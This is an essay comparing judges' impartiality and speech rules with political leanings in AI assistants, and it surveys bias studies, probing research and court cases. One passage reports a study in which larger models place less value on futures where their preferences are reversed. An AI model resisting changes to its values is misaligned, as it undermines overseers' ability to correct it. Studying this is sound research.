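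*Judicial Politics and Decisionmaking* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2017) reports a larger set of 25 experiments on more than 2,200 judges, using bankruptcy, criminal and civil cases. The judges' politics made either no difference or a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and Rachlinski and colleagues concluded that judges are not "politicians in robes". For a rough comparison with real votes, a quarter of a standard deviation is about 12 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides judges evenly. That is close to the 13-point gap that Sunstein and colleagues found in real votes and larger than Cohen's 7-point gap, although Cohen's is bigger as a proportion because weaker parties win so seldom. People who call judges political and people who deny it seem to disagree more about how to describe the effect than about its size.

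### What holds judges back

Courts have several devices that could keep a judge's politics in check, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Binding texts and precedents limit the results a judge can reach. A higher court's precedent, for example, may rule out the reading of a statute that the judge would prefer. Sunstein and colleagues think clear law constrains judges strongly, and the near-unanimous commerce cases are consistent with that. The effect is hard to measure, though, because the clearest law keeps disputes out of court. Kahan's study provides more direct support, since its judges mostly agreed on what two ambiguous statutes meant, even without colleagues to consult or a higher court to review their answers.

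A judge who gives written reasons has to find a justification that other lawyers will accept, and they can attack it if it is poor. Cohen found almost the same proportional gap in published and unpublished decisions, and in percentage points the published gap was larger. If scrutiny restrained partisanship, one might expect the published gap to be smaller, because other courts and lawyers read published decisions more closely. This is a weak test because judges tend to publish the harder cases, where there is more room to disagree. Still, a capable judge can usually write a respectable opinion for either side of a close case, and these results give little sign that giving reasons does much to remove a leaning.

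Adversarial argument lets the judge hear each side's reply to the other. Its effect on partisanship has hardly been tested, because both sides normally submit written arguments in an appeal, so there is no comparison group. Cohen did compare cases in which lawyers argued in person with cases in which they did not, and found a partisan gap in both.

The best evidence comes from panels of judges. In the cases that Sunstein and colleagues studied, panels of three Democratic appointees reached a liberal result 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when one of the three was a Republican appointee. The rate was 34 percent for three Republican appointees and 39 percent when one of the three was a Democratic appointee. The majority on a mixed panel could always have outvoted the third judge. Cohen found a similar pattern, and a lone Republican again moved the result more than a lone Democrat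 did.

Sunstein and colleagues offer several explanations. The judge in the minority may persuade the others, or may trade a vote for a more moderate opinion. That judge may also act as a whistleblower, deterring the majority from stretching the law because a dissent could expose it. Or the minority judge may go along with the others because dissenting is not worth the trouble. Mixed panels therefore make results less extreme, but not necessarily more correct. On abortion and the death penalty, however, judges voted in much the same way whoever sat with them.

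Appeals are meant to correct trial judges' errors, but appellate judges have politics too. India Education Diary's *NYU Study Uncovers Rising Partisanship in Federal Circuit Courts of Appeals* reports on a paper by Cohen and the economist Rajeev Dehejia. Panels of Democratic appointees were 6.9 percentage points more likely to reverse Republican trial judges than Democratic ones, and Republican panels were 3.6 points less likely to reverse fellow Republicans. Some of this partisan difference may be useful, if judges from the other party notice errors that friendly ones overlook. But a litigant whose trial judge and appeal panel share a leaning gets less protection from an appeal than the rules are meant to provide. A further appeal seldom helps, since the U.S. Supreme Court decided about 70 cases in 2020 and the circuit courts about 50,000.

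Institutions can also make it harder for judges to keep politics out of their rulings. The American Constitution Society's *Partisan Justice* points out that almost every state selects and retains judges in ways that expose them to political pressure, often by making them face the voters again. Ginsburg and O'Connor had the same worry in *White*. The judges in Kahan's experiment came from state courts, but they could not lose an election over their decisions in it.

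### Character or institution

Judges seem to keep their politics out of their rulings well when the question is whether to favor a party, and less well when the law leaves them a choice between values. In most appeals, changing the judges' political party would probably not change the result. But the exceptions are too common and consistent for a few bad judges to explain.

Character does not seem to explain the judges' successes, since Kahan's results on climate change and marijuana suggest that judges are not unusually fair-minded about other things. Experience as a judge does not seem to explain them either, since lawyers who had never sat on a bench did about as well. Kahan and colleagues credit legal training and practice, which teach people to notice the legally relevant features of a case and ignore the rest. They call this skill "situation sense," a term from the legal scholar Karl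 Llewellyn. The intermediate result for law students fits their account but is only suggestive, because nobody followed the same people from law school to the bench, and people who go into law may differ from others to begin with.

Judges' neutrality therefore seems to come mostly from institutions, including the profession that trains them as well as the courts where they sit. Training appears to protect judges against favoritism, and mixed panels moderate some of the differences that remain. Individual conscience surely plays some part, but none of these studies isolates it.

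Anyone writing rules for an AI assistant would therefore do better to copy the conditions under which judges keep their promise to be impartial than to copy the promise itself. These conditions include a narrow task, shared standards for doing it, long practice in applying them, and review by someone with different politics. The assistant's developer would have to supply them, because an assistant doesn't work within a court system that already does.

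The record of judges supports only part of the analogy. It gives some reason to hope that training can teach a model to apply the same standard to a claim whichever side makes it, but much less reason to expect neutrality on questions like whether abortion should be legal, where no agreed standard decides the answer. Judges with the same training and the same constitution still divide by party on such questions.

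## What it means for a model to have a political opinion

A judge's opinion exists whether or not the judge states it. A judge who has never spoken publicly about the death penalty may have opposed it since law school. Rules that restrict judges' speech but not their beliefs assume that the two are separate. Similar rules make sense for an AI assistant only if the model has something like opinions that exist independently of what it says.

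People who say that a model "opposes the death penalty" may be referring to any of four things. A forced answer is what the model picks when the user allows only "agree" or "disagree". A stable tendency is a pattern that persists when the wording of requests changes, so that the model's essays, speeches and summaries consistently oppose the death penalty. An internal representation is a pattern in the model's computations that stands for a political position and affects what the model writes. An endorsed conviction is a view the model would still hold after weighing the best objections and learning where the view came from.

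A judge who sincerely opposes the death penalty normally has all four, so nobody needs to separate them. In models they come apart.

### Forced answers

Early researchers gave models questionnaires written for people. They often used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It offers two degrees of agreement and two of disagreement, with no neutral option, and scores people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier studies that had used the quiz on language models. Ten of them used prompts worded to make the model pick an option.

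Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the quiz without that pressure. Even the most compliant model failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time, and four models, including three versions of GPT, never picked one. In a sample of 100 replies that picked no option, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. Pressure changed some models' behavior. The most forceful prompt warned that unless the model picked an option, the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 usually complied with prompts like this, while GPT-4 almost never did.

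The answers also depended on trivial changes of wording. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers contradicted each other like this on 23 of the 62 statements. When the researchers asked for opinion pieces and blog posts instead of a choice from a list, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements.

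Those models are now obsolete, but the method is still in use. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same quiz, with the caveat that the results show positions on the quiz, not unconstrained political reasoning. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave 43 models survey questions with fixed options and found that most leaned left or center-left. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues used a quiz from the 2022 Danish election that matches voters with candidates. All the models they tested scored at the center or to its left, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

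These results point in a fairly consistent direction, and even GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the quiz however Röttger and colleagues phrased it. Forced answers can therefore suggest a leaning, but they are poor evidence of an opinion on any particular question, because a person who must tick a box will tick one even on a subject they have never thought about.

### Tendencies that survive rewording

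In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for political leanings in how models help with writing, a common use of assistants. From logs of real conversations, they extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for requests, such as "write a blog about". They combined every template with a neutral, a positive and a negative version of every issue, producing about 2.5 million prompts. They ran the prompts from 1,000 of the templates on eight models from late 2024 and collected five replies to each. Another model sorted the replies into five classes, from wholly favorable to wholly unfavorable, with a separate class for refusals. They counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its replies to the neutral version fell into one class.

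Every model had a default stance on more than 70 percent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212. Its stance was neutral on 69 of those, including the ethics of abortion, and positive or negative on the other 111. Hardly anyone would object to some of these, such as its negative stance on domestic violence. But it also wrote favorably about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions when the request took no side.

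These defaults affected how well the model followed instructions. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive pieces on 167 issues when asked for a positive view, and consistently negative pieces on 197 when asked for a negative one. The more favorable its default on an issue, the less often it wrote a wholly negative piece on request (a correlation of −0.65). It often added unrequested points for the other side. If it does this more to one side's essays than to the other's, it is not even-handed, regardless of what it believes, if anything.

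For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters who had answered questions on the website iSideWith. They used a scale from −1 (everyone opposed) to +1 (everyone in favor). On average, the models were about 0.3 points from Democratic voters and 0.8 from Republican voters, and they were closer to Democrats on 17 issues. On the death penalty, the largest models scored about −0.5, while Democrats were almost evenly divided at −0.04. The 20 issues may not be typical of American politics, and the voters were volunteers. The comparison also does not show why the models hold these positions. A model might support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, rather than because Democrats support it.

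Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether a model's preferences also fit together. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them, with each pair in both orders. They then gave each event an average value, μ, and a spread, σ, that allows for inconsistent choices. The probability that a model prefers event x to event y is

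P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between the two values into a probability. The result is one half when the values are equal and approaches 1 as x pulls ahead. If a single set of values predicts most of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent.

The fit improved as models became more capable. The largest models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Coin flips would produce such a circle in a quarter of triples, but the rate for these models was below 1 percent. When Mazeika and colleagues replaced the everyday events with 150 American policy proposals, most of the models had similar preferences, which is consistent with earlier reports of a shared left-leaning bias.

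Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". But they collected the models' preferences by telling them to answer only "A" or "B". The preferences were coherent, which shows that the answers were not random, but not that the models would have taken sides if they hadn't been forced to choose. The researchers therefore also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 percent of the time. So the preferences are not just an artifact of the forced choice. Still, their coherence doesn't show that the models hold convictions, since a party manifesto can be coherent too.

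Some leanings are less stable. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the user wrote in. That looks more like a reflection of the available texts than an opinion. Yet none of the prompting techniques tested changed the models' stances on the blockade of Qatar or the treatment of Palestinians. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) also found that leanings varied considerably between languages. A leaning that persists however a question is worded in English may therefore disappear when the question is asked in Arabic.

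### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, as Vivek (2026) reported in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, a new analysis compared how six chatbots handled political questions. The Washington Post had asked them about subjects including taxes on the wealthy, single-payer health care, the death penalty, trans rights and whether the United States should conquer new territory. It checked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives these results:

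| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the remaining 93 percent of its answers and Claude in the remaining 57 percent. Few answers gave only right-leaning arguments. GPT-5.5 gave one such answer and Gemini gave none. Grok gave the most, but it still gave more answers with only left-leaning arguments. Arya's result is the most surprising, because Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built the model on conservative principles. Evidently, a developer's politics don't carry over directly to its model.

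The Post limited answers to 30 words and used the companies' programming interfaces, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a brief summary of the test. Thirty words leave little room for a second side, so the test may exaggerate how one-sided the models are in ordinary use. But Gemini nearly always included both sides within the same limit. The use of programming interfaces matters for Claude in particular, because Anthropic's system prompt asking for even-handedness applies on its website but not through those interfaces. Visitors to the website may therefore see fewer one-sided answers than the Post did.

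The Decoder also objects to the labels, because some positions that count as right-leaning conflict with scientific consensus and a model should not give those equal weight. The objection is fair where the dispute is about facts, but it doesn't justify one-sided answers on the death penalty, which GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both gave when their answers opposed it.

A May 2026 study by Forum AI, reported in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), found a different result for Grok. Researchers asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. The biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mostly right. Both findings could be correct, since the two teams asked different questions. Even within the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights but leaned left on many other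 subjects. It is therefore safer to describe how a model leans on particular questions than to place it on the political spectrum.

### Looking inside the model

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple formula that estimates some property from those numbers. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three small open models to produce a statement by each of 552 American politicians, and trained probes to predict from the activations how liberal or conservative the politician's voting record was.

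The best probe in each model ranked the politicians almost correctly, with a correlation of about 0.85, compared with 0.15 for probes trained on shuffled scores. The successful probes also ranked 400 news outlets by political slant without further training, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80, so they had picked up something more general than politicians' names. Kim and colleagues then shifted the activations along the same direction while the models wrote about nine issues, and the text became more liberal or more conservative as intended. Without the shift, all three models' texts leaned liberal.

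This is good evidence that models represent political perspectives internally and that these representations affect what they write, but much weaker evidence that models have political opinions. A model that can imitate both Elizabeth Warren and Rand Paul must have some way to tell them apart, as must any political journalist, whatever the journalist's own politics. The probes found that the model represents differences between American political views, but did not show which views, if any, the model itself holds.

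In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) measured where the model Llama 3.1 8B placed about 9,500 common words on a line from "liberal" to "conservative" and on another from "good" to "bad". When they told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good", with a correlation of 0.75. When they told it to respond as a conservative Republican, words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good", with a correlation of 0.79. With no instruction, the model hardly associated either side with goodness, and the correlation was 0.02. With an instruction to be a helpful assistant, it was 0.21.

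Yet the same model was one of the eight that leaned towards Democratic voters in IssueBench. A model's writing can apparently lean liberal without the model having a general judgment that liberal things are good. The leaning could come from many separate habits, such as one about carbon emissions and another about same-sex marriage, although word associations test this only indirectly.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates the tweets of Republican members of Congress from those of Democrats, then removed it while the model completed political sentences. Its completion of a sentence about Bernie Sanders became a bland biography, but the model still described Medicare for All as a step back for patient care and warned that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. Tam suggests that the remaining leaning may be spread throughout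 the model, have more than one dimension, or re-emerge later in processing. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to learn separate directions for several political dimensions, which may suit such leanings better than a single left-right direction.

Developers therefore can't yet read a model's politics directly from its internals. Kozlowski and colleagues also trained probes to detect truth and morality in a model with no assigned role. When they assigned the model a political role, the same probes gave politically slanted ratings of controversial statements.

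### Conviction on reflection

The nearest thing to evidence that models endorse their own preferences comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They took pairs of events where a model preferred one to the other, described a future in which that preference had reversed, and measured how much the model valued that future. Larger models valued these futures less, especially when the original preference was strong. They add that this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

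Wanting to keep a preference is also different from endorsing it on reflection. A stubborn person may hold on to a preference without ever examining it. To test for endorsement properly, researchers would show a model the best objections to its leaning and evidence of where the leaning came from. They would then repeat the question in many separate conversations and check whether the reasons the model gave affected its answers. Mazeika and colleagues did not ask for reasons.

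Even a model that passed such a test would be hard to interpret, because developers train models in how to talk about themselves. A model will defend its views, or deny having any, if it was trained to, which leaves open whether the denial is honest. In their 2024 paper, Röttger and colleagues placed the models they tested somewhere between having a single stable character and playing many roles. On some statements a model gave the same answer however they asked, and on others its opinion seemed to vary widely with the prompt. Endorsed conviction requires a stable character, at least on the question at hand.

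### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Since researchers keep finding leanings, perhaps no developer can get rid of them. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that an AI system can never fully achieve it. Their argument has six premises:

1. Every response to a political topic takes some position. The ideal of neutrality itself promotes values such as tolerance and civility.
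2. The political spectrum has no neutral point. Moderate views lie between left and right, but they are political views too.
3. Doing nothing is not neutral, because it favors whichever side is already stronger.
4. Nobody can confirm that an action was neutral, since its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.
5. People produce the training data and judge the model's answers, and their biases enter the model.
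6. Models produce text partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

Fisher and colleagues do not tell developers to give up. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. They rate each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control:

| Approximation | How it works | What it sacrifices |
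|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information instead of an answer | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | The model's answer carries a label describing its bias | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Users get much the same answer whoever they are | User control |
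| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model with a matching bias | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer describes the model's overall bias | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different biases | Safety, clarity |

Two of these resemble the two ways to read party impartiality for assistants. Under uniform neutrality, an assistant treats users alike, which is not enough on its own, and under reasonable pluralism, it treats positions alike.

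The argument works against neutrality defined as a complete absence of favor, but judges have never had to meet that standard. Scalia thought judges could not lack preconceptions but could still be impartial between parties. A judge can insist on civility in court without favoring the landlord over the tenant, and an assistant can likewise rely on values that both sides of a dispute accept. An assistant would take a moderate position if it recommended half of a gun restriction, but not if it set out the cases for and against the restriction. Its developer can also test its conduct with paired prompts, without knowing anyone's intentions. Biased data and randomness explain why models fall short, but small errors that vary in direction are much less serious than a constant tilt.

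The premise about inaction is harder to answer. Fisher and colleagues point out that a refusal could keep members of a minority group from learning their rights. This is a good reason to give people information, but not to tell them which side to support. On a pure question of values, silence may still help the status quo a little.

None of these replies removes the difficulty that someone has to decide which questions are contested and which viewpoints are reasonable enough to include, and that decision can't be neutral between everyone. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the word "reasonable" is itself open to dispute. Developers have to make the decision themselves and defend it.

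### The kind of opinion that rules can govern

Judicial norms separate holding an opinion from stating it. A developer can apply that distinction to a model only if the model has something like an opinion that exists even when it isn't being stated, and that testers can detect. A forced answer doesn't qualify, because it appears only when someone demands it. An endorsed conviction would be the closest match to a judge's opinion, but nobody can reliably establish that a model has one. The internal representations found so far mostly track other people's politics, and their connection to approval changes with the role the model is playing.

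A stable tendency meets both conditions. A model like GPT-4o-mini could decline to say what it thinks of gender-inclusive language and still praise it in most of the blog posts and speeches that users request. Its developer can therefore write one rule about stating opinions and another about keeping leanings out of the work, and test each separately. The comparison with judges is imperfect because a judge's opinion may never affect a ruling, whereas a stable tendency by definition shows in what the model produces. The tendency is therefore more like the voting records that Cohen counted than like a judge's private remarks.

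Leanings of this kind matter even if models have no opinions, because someone who asks for a balanced briefing on carbon emissions and gets a one-sided one is still misinformed. Asking a second assistant may not help. In the courts of appeals, a judge appointed by the other party tends to moderate a panel, but the eight models in IssueBench had nearly identical leanings. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), even the least similar pair averaged 0.02. The clearest exceptions concerned Chinese politics, where the largest Qwen model, developed in China, was more favorable to the country's political system than the other models were. The gap between Gemini and GPT-5.5 in the Post's test suggests that users may now learn more by comparing assistants.

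A company is better placed than its model to explain the model's political leaning. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan, who wants companies to be clear about their value systems so that people know what they are using. A company can explain its values without deciding whether its model believes anything.

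## What judges may say in public

A judge who opposes the death penalty could say so in a dissent, a lecture, a newspaper interview or a campaign promise. Codes of conduct treat these four statements very differently. The codes restrict judges' speech for several reasons, only some of which apply to an AI assistant.

### Rulings, lectures and pending cases

Judges have the most freedom in their rulings, where their job is to give a view on the law. The main American rule on judges' comments about cases, Rule 2.10 of the American Bar Association's model code, does not restrict public statements that judges make as part of their official duties. The Indiana Courts' *Indiana Code of Judicial Conduct* (1993), which contains a version of this rule, also allows judges to explain court procedures and discuss lawsuits in which they are personally a party. Judges can still face discipline for how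 they word a ruling. In 2019, Romanian law allowed the authorities to discipline judges for inappropriate language in a judgment, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Danileţ v. Romania* (2025).

The Consultative Council of European Judges, an advisory body that the court quoted, believes that individual judges have an ethical duty to explain the justice system to the public. Most European countries discourage or forbid comment by judges on pending cases. Some extend this to decided cases, and some make an exception for academic work. The exception makes sense because general teaching does not reveal how a particular litigant's case will be decided. A judge can lecture on how courts have interpreted self-defense, but not on whether the defendant in next week's trial acted in self-defense.

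Rule 2.10 forbids judges from making public comments that could reasonably be expected to change the result of a case or make it less fair. This applies to cases in any court, including those not yet filed. The rule also forbids private remarks that might substantially interfere with a fair trial, and judges must hold their staff to the same limits.

An earlier version of the association's model code, adopted in 1972, told judges to abstain from all public comment on pending cases. The supreme courts of California, New Jersey and Oregon upheld that ban against free-speech challenges, according to the Judicial Conduct Reporter's *Public comments on cases* (2023). The National Center for State Courts says the association still narrowed the ban in 1990 out of concern that it was "overbroad and unenforceable". American judges now have to consider a comment's likely effect, as well as whether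 a case is pending.

### Endorsing candidates

For most of American history, judges campaigned openly. *The Political Activities of Judges* (McKoski, 2018) describes how John Jay ran for governor of New York while Chief Justice of the United States. In 1800, Justice Samuel Chase took time off from the Supreme Court to give speeches for President John Adams. The American Bar Association's 1924 canons warned judges that political activity would expose them to a "suspicion of being warped by political bias", but few changed their behavior until state disciplinary commissions began to enforce such rules in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

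Under Rule 4.1, judges may not publicly endorse or oppose a candidate for any public office, make speeches for a party, or lead one. They may still vote. The Indiana Courts' *Indiana Code of Judicial Conduct* (2011) also allows judges who hold their seats through partisan elections to name their party, and allows any judge to attend campaign events with a relative who is running for office.

A comment on the rule explains that endorsements abuse the prestige of judicial office to help somebody else, a kind of abuse that a separate rule covers in general. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* (1998) give the example of a judge who mentions being a judge to a traffic official, hoping for better treatment. A judge who endorses a candidate for mayor uses the office in a similar way to help the candidate. People respect the judge's opinion because of the judge's work in court,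 which has nothing to do with who would make a good mayor.

### Announcing a view and pledging a result

Under *White*, states cannot stop judicial candidates from announcing their views on disputed issues. A comment on Rule 4.1 allows such announcements but advises judges who make them to add that they will apply the law regardless of their personal views. The rule still forbids pledges, promises and commitments on issues likely to come before the court if they are inconsistent with deciding cases impartially.

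A judicial candidate may say, "I believe the death penalty is wrong," but not, "I will never uphold a death sentence." Both statements reveal the same opinion, but the pledge is worse because it commits the candidate to a result before hearing the case. A judge who has only announced a view can change it after hearing a good argument, with some embarrassment, while one who has made a pledge would have to break a promise to voters. A prosecutor would then have to show that the law supports a death sentence and also hope that the judge is willing to break that promise.

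A pledge also offers voters something in return for their support, which gives the judge a personal stake in keeping it. Ginsburg had the same worry about announcements, but it applies more strongly to pledges, because voters who hear an announcement learn only what the judge thinks and have to guess how that will affect future cases.

The comment on Rule 4.1 is meant to keep candidates from avoiding this distinction by choosing their words carefully. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering the whole statement, would believe that the candidate had undertaken to reach a particular result. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Texas Code of Judicial Conduct* extends the ban to pledges about classes of cases or litigants that suggest the judge is "predisposed to a probable decision". A promise to always believe police officers would probably break that rule, even though it mentions no particular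 case.

The American Bar Association has loosened its limits on what judicial candidates may say. The National Center for State Courts' *communicating with voters study materials* show that the 1990 model code forbade statements that "commit or appear to commit" candidates on issues likely to reach the court. The 2003 wording, quoted in National Review's *The Actual Rule*, covers only pledges, promises and commitments that are inconsistent with impartial judging. However, the change also made it easier for candidates to hint at a commitment without making one.

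Judicial candidates may make some promises, such as to clear a backlog of cases, start court on time or avoid favoritism in hiring. These promises concern how the court will work and leave open who will win a case.

### What the restrictions protect

Some of these rules protect litigants. The ban on pledges gives each side a judge who can still be persuaded, and the rule on pending cases stops a judge's remarks from influencing a jury or another court. Rule 2.10 also covers private remarks, because a comment to a colleague could harm a defendant even if the public never hears it.

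Other restrictions protect public confidence in the courts, so how a statement looks matters even if it affects no case. Judge Frédéric Krenc, in a separate opinion in *Danileţ*, wrote that judges who express their views implicate the whole justice system. Someone who reads an angry political post by a judge in another city may start to doubt the judge who will hear their own case.

The ban on endorsements also keeps the prestige of the office out of politics. This reason applies even when nobody doubts the judge's fairness, and it gets stronger as public trust grows, because a trusted judge's endorsement is more valuable.

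### Danileţ's Facebook posts

Vasilică-Cristi Danileţ was a judge at a county court in Cluj, Romania, and a well-known commentator on the justice system who had about 50,000 Facebook followers. In December 2018, Romania's president extended the term of the head of the army, and the Ministry of Defense objected. On January 9, 2019, Danileţ wrote that people were trying to discredit the police, the army, prosecutors and other institutions, and asked what it would mean to bring them under political control. He pointed out that the constitution makes the army responsible for preserving constitutional democracy. He asked what would happen if soldiers came out on the streets to defend it, and whether readers would be surprised to learn that this was constitutional.

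The next day, Danileţ shared an interview in which a prosecutor criticized reforms of the justice system and the release of dangerous prisoners. He praised the prosecutor as one "with some blood in his veins". Verfassungsblog's *Judging Independence* (2025) explains the Romanian idiom as a compliment to someone's courage, while the Romanian government called it crude.

Judicial inspectors opened a case that same day. In May 2019, a disciplinary board of nine judges found, with three dissenting, that Danileţ had damaged the image of the justice system, and it cut his pay by 5 percent for two months. Romania's High Court upheld the penalty. Danileţ complained to the European Court of Human Rights, where a chamber ruled for him by four votes to three. The government then took the case to the Grand Chamber, the court's highest panel.

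Judges have a duty of discretion, which requires them to show restraint so that the public can trust the courts. The Grand Chamber set out five criteria for weighing this duty against a judge's freedom of expression on social media, and none automatically outweighs the others.

| Criterion | What it covers | What the majority found |
|---|---|---|
| Content and form | Whether the subject is of public interest, and whether the language is clear and restrained | Both posts concerned matters of public interest, though the one about the army should have been clearer |
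| Context and capacity | The surrounding debate and the judge's position | Danileţ was joining live debates, and ordinary judges may do so as well as court presidents |
| Consequences | The harm a post did or was likely to do, and who could read it | Nothing showed that either post had harmed the courts |
| Severity of the sanction | The penalty and its effect on other judges | Even a small pay cut could discourage judges from speaking |
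| Procedural safeguards | Independent review, with proper reasons | Danileţ got an independent review, but the reasons were inadequate |

The majority gave judges extra room to speak when democracy or the rule of law is under serious threat. Judges may then defend judicial independence and the constitutional order, and express opinions on politically sensitive subjects. The Consultative Council of European Judges goes further and says judges in that situation have a duty to speak. The court treated speaking out as a limited right, and judges should always ask whether a reasonable, informed observer would think their conduct could compromise their independence or impartiality.

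The government argued that the dispute over the army chief might have ended up in court, and it did five days after the post. The majority answered that judges could hardly discuss anything if every well-publicized controversy counted as a future case. It found, by ten votes to seven, that Romania had violated Danileţ's freedom of expression.

The judges were even more closely divided, nine to eight, over whether the Romanian authorities could fault the posts themselves. Krenc voted with the majority only because he thought the pay cut excessive. He agreed with the seven dissenters that the authorities could find that Danileţ had gone too far.

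The dissenters argued that judges have wider freedom only when they speak in an official capacity about the justice system. Danileţ had spoken as a private individual, so in their view his duty of discretion still applied in full. They thought a sitting judge should not write anything that readers could take as an appeal to force. They also objected that foreign judges who did not speak Romanian were overruling Romanian courts on whether an idiom was proper. They worried that the ruling protected judges who behave like "ordinary influencers". Knops (2026), in *Individual or always a judge?*, finds their view of private speech striking because it suggests that a judge is never off duty.

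The dissenters' best point is that, whatever Danileţ meant, a judge who invites 50,000 people to imagine the army on the streets should expect to alarm some of them. But the risk to litigants was small, since he sat in Cluj and the case about the army chief went to courts above his own. The remaining concern was public confidence, and the majority was right to ask for evidence of harm. Without that requirement, the authorities could punish almost any remark they disliked by saying it damaged the image of the courts.

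Danileţ's evidence suggests that this danger was real. In late 2018, the same inspectors had dropped cases against two other judges who posted on Facebook. One had supported police officers who brutally put down an anti-government protest, and the other had complained about "the country's homosexual orientation" after a referendum to ban same-sex marriage failed. These cases show how much a vague duty of restraint depends on who enforces it, though two cases do not prove that the inspectors were biased.

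### Ginsburg and Wolf

In July 2016, during the presidential campaign, Justice Ginsburg called Donald Trump a "faker" and told a reporter she couldn't imagine the country with him as president. McKoski sees this as a return to older habits and compares it with Chief Justice Earl Warren's open opposition to Richard Nixon in 1962. Within days, Ginsburg said she regretted the remarks and that judges should avoid commenting on candidates.

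Under the *Code of Conduct for United States Judges*, federal judges should not publicly oppose candidates, but the code did not bind Supreme Court justices. Lawyers Defending American Democracy's *Model Code of Conduct for U.S. Supreme Court Justices* (2023) notes that the American Bar Association was still urging the Court to adopt an ethics code in February 2023. The Court adopted one that November.

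Ginsburg's remarks raised all the concerns behind the restrictions. She used the prestige of the Court against a candidate and gave his supporters a reason to distrust it. Her remarks were also about a person rather than an issue, so Scalia's defense in *White* of announcing views does not help a justice who criticizes a man whose policies may soon come before her.

Whether a candidate threatens democracy is often the main thing the parties disagree about. If each judge may decide when such a threat justifies speaking out, judges on both sides will find reasons to do so. This weakens the defense that Ginsburg was right to speak out because she saw Trump as a threat to the rule of law. Danileţ's posts were easier to defend because he did not name a candidate or ask anyone to vote for or against one.

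Mark Wolf, a federal trial judge in Massachusetts and a Reagan appointee, chose a different solution. He resigned in November 2025 and explained in *The Atlantic* that he could no longer accept the limits on what judges may say in public. He wanted to speak against what he considered the Trump administration's partisan use of the law. Resigning left him free to campaign with some of the prestige of a former judge, but without the power to decide cases.

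### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's 2025 post on political bias lists what the company considers ideal behavior on political subjects. On Anthropic's own platforms, Claude should:

- avoid giving political opinions that users have not asked for, and lean towards balanced information;
- be accurate and thorough on any topic;
- make the best case for most viewpoints on request, well enough that people who hold them would recognize their own position (a standard known as the Ideological Turing Test);
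- represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus;
- prefer neutral words to politically loaded ones;
- engage respectfully with a range of views, and generally avoid unsolicited judgment or persuasion.

Most of this list is about the quality of Claude's work. Only the points about unsolicited opinions and persuasion resemble the limits on what judges may say in public. The different kinds of judicial speech have rough equivalents for an assistant:

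| What a judge does | Closest equivalent for an assistant | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| Gives reasons in a ruling | Explains why the evidence supports a factual answer | Do this fully |
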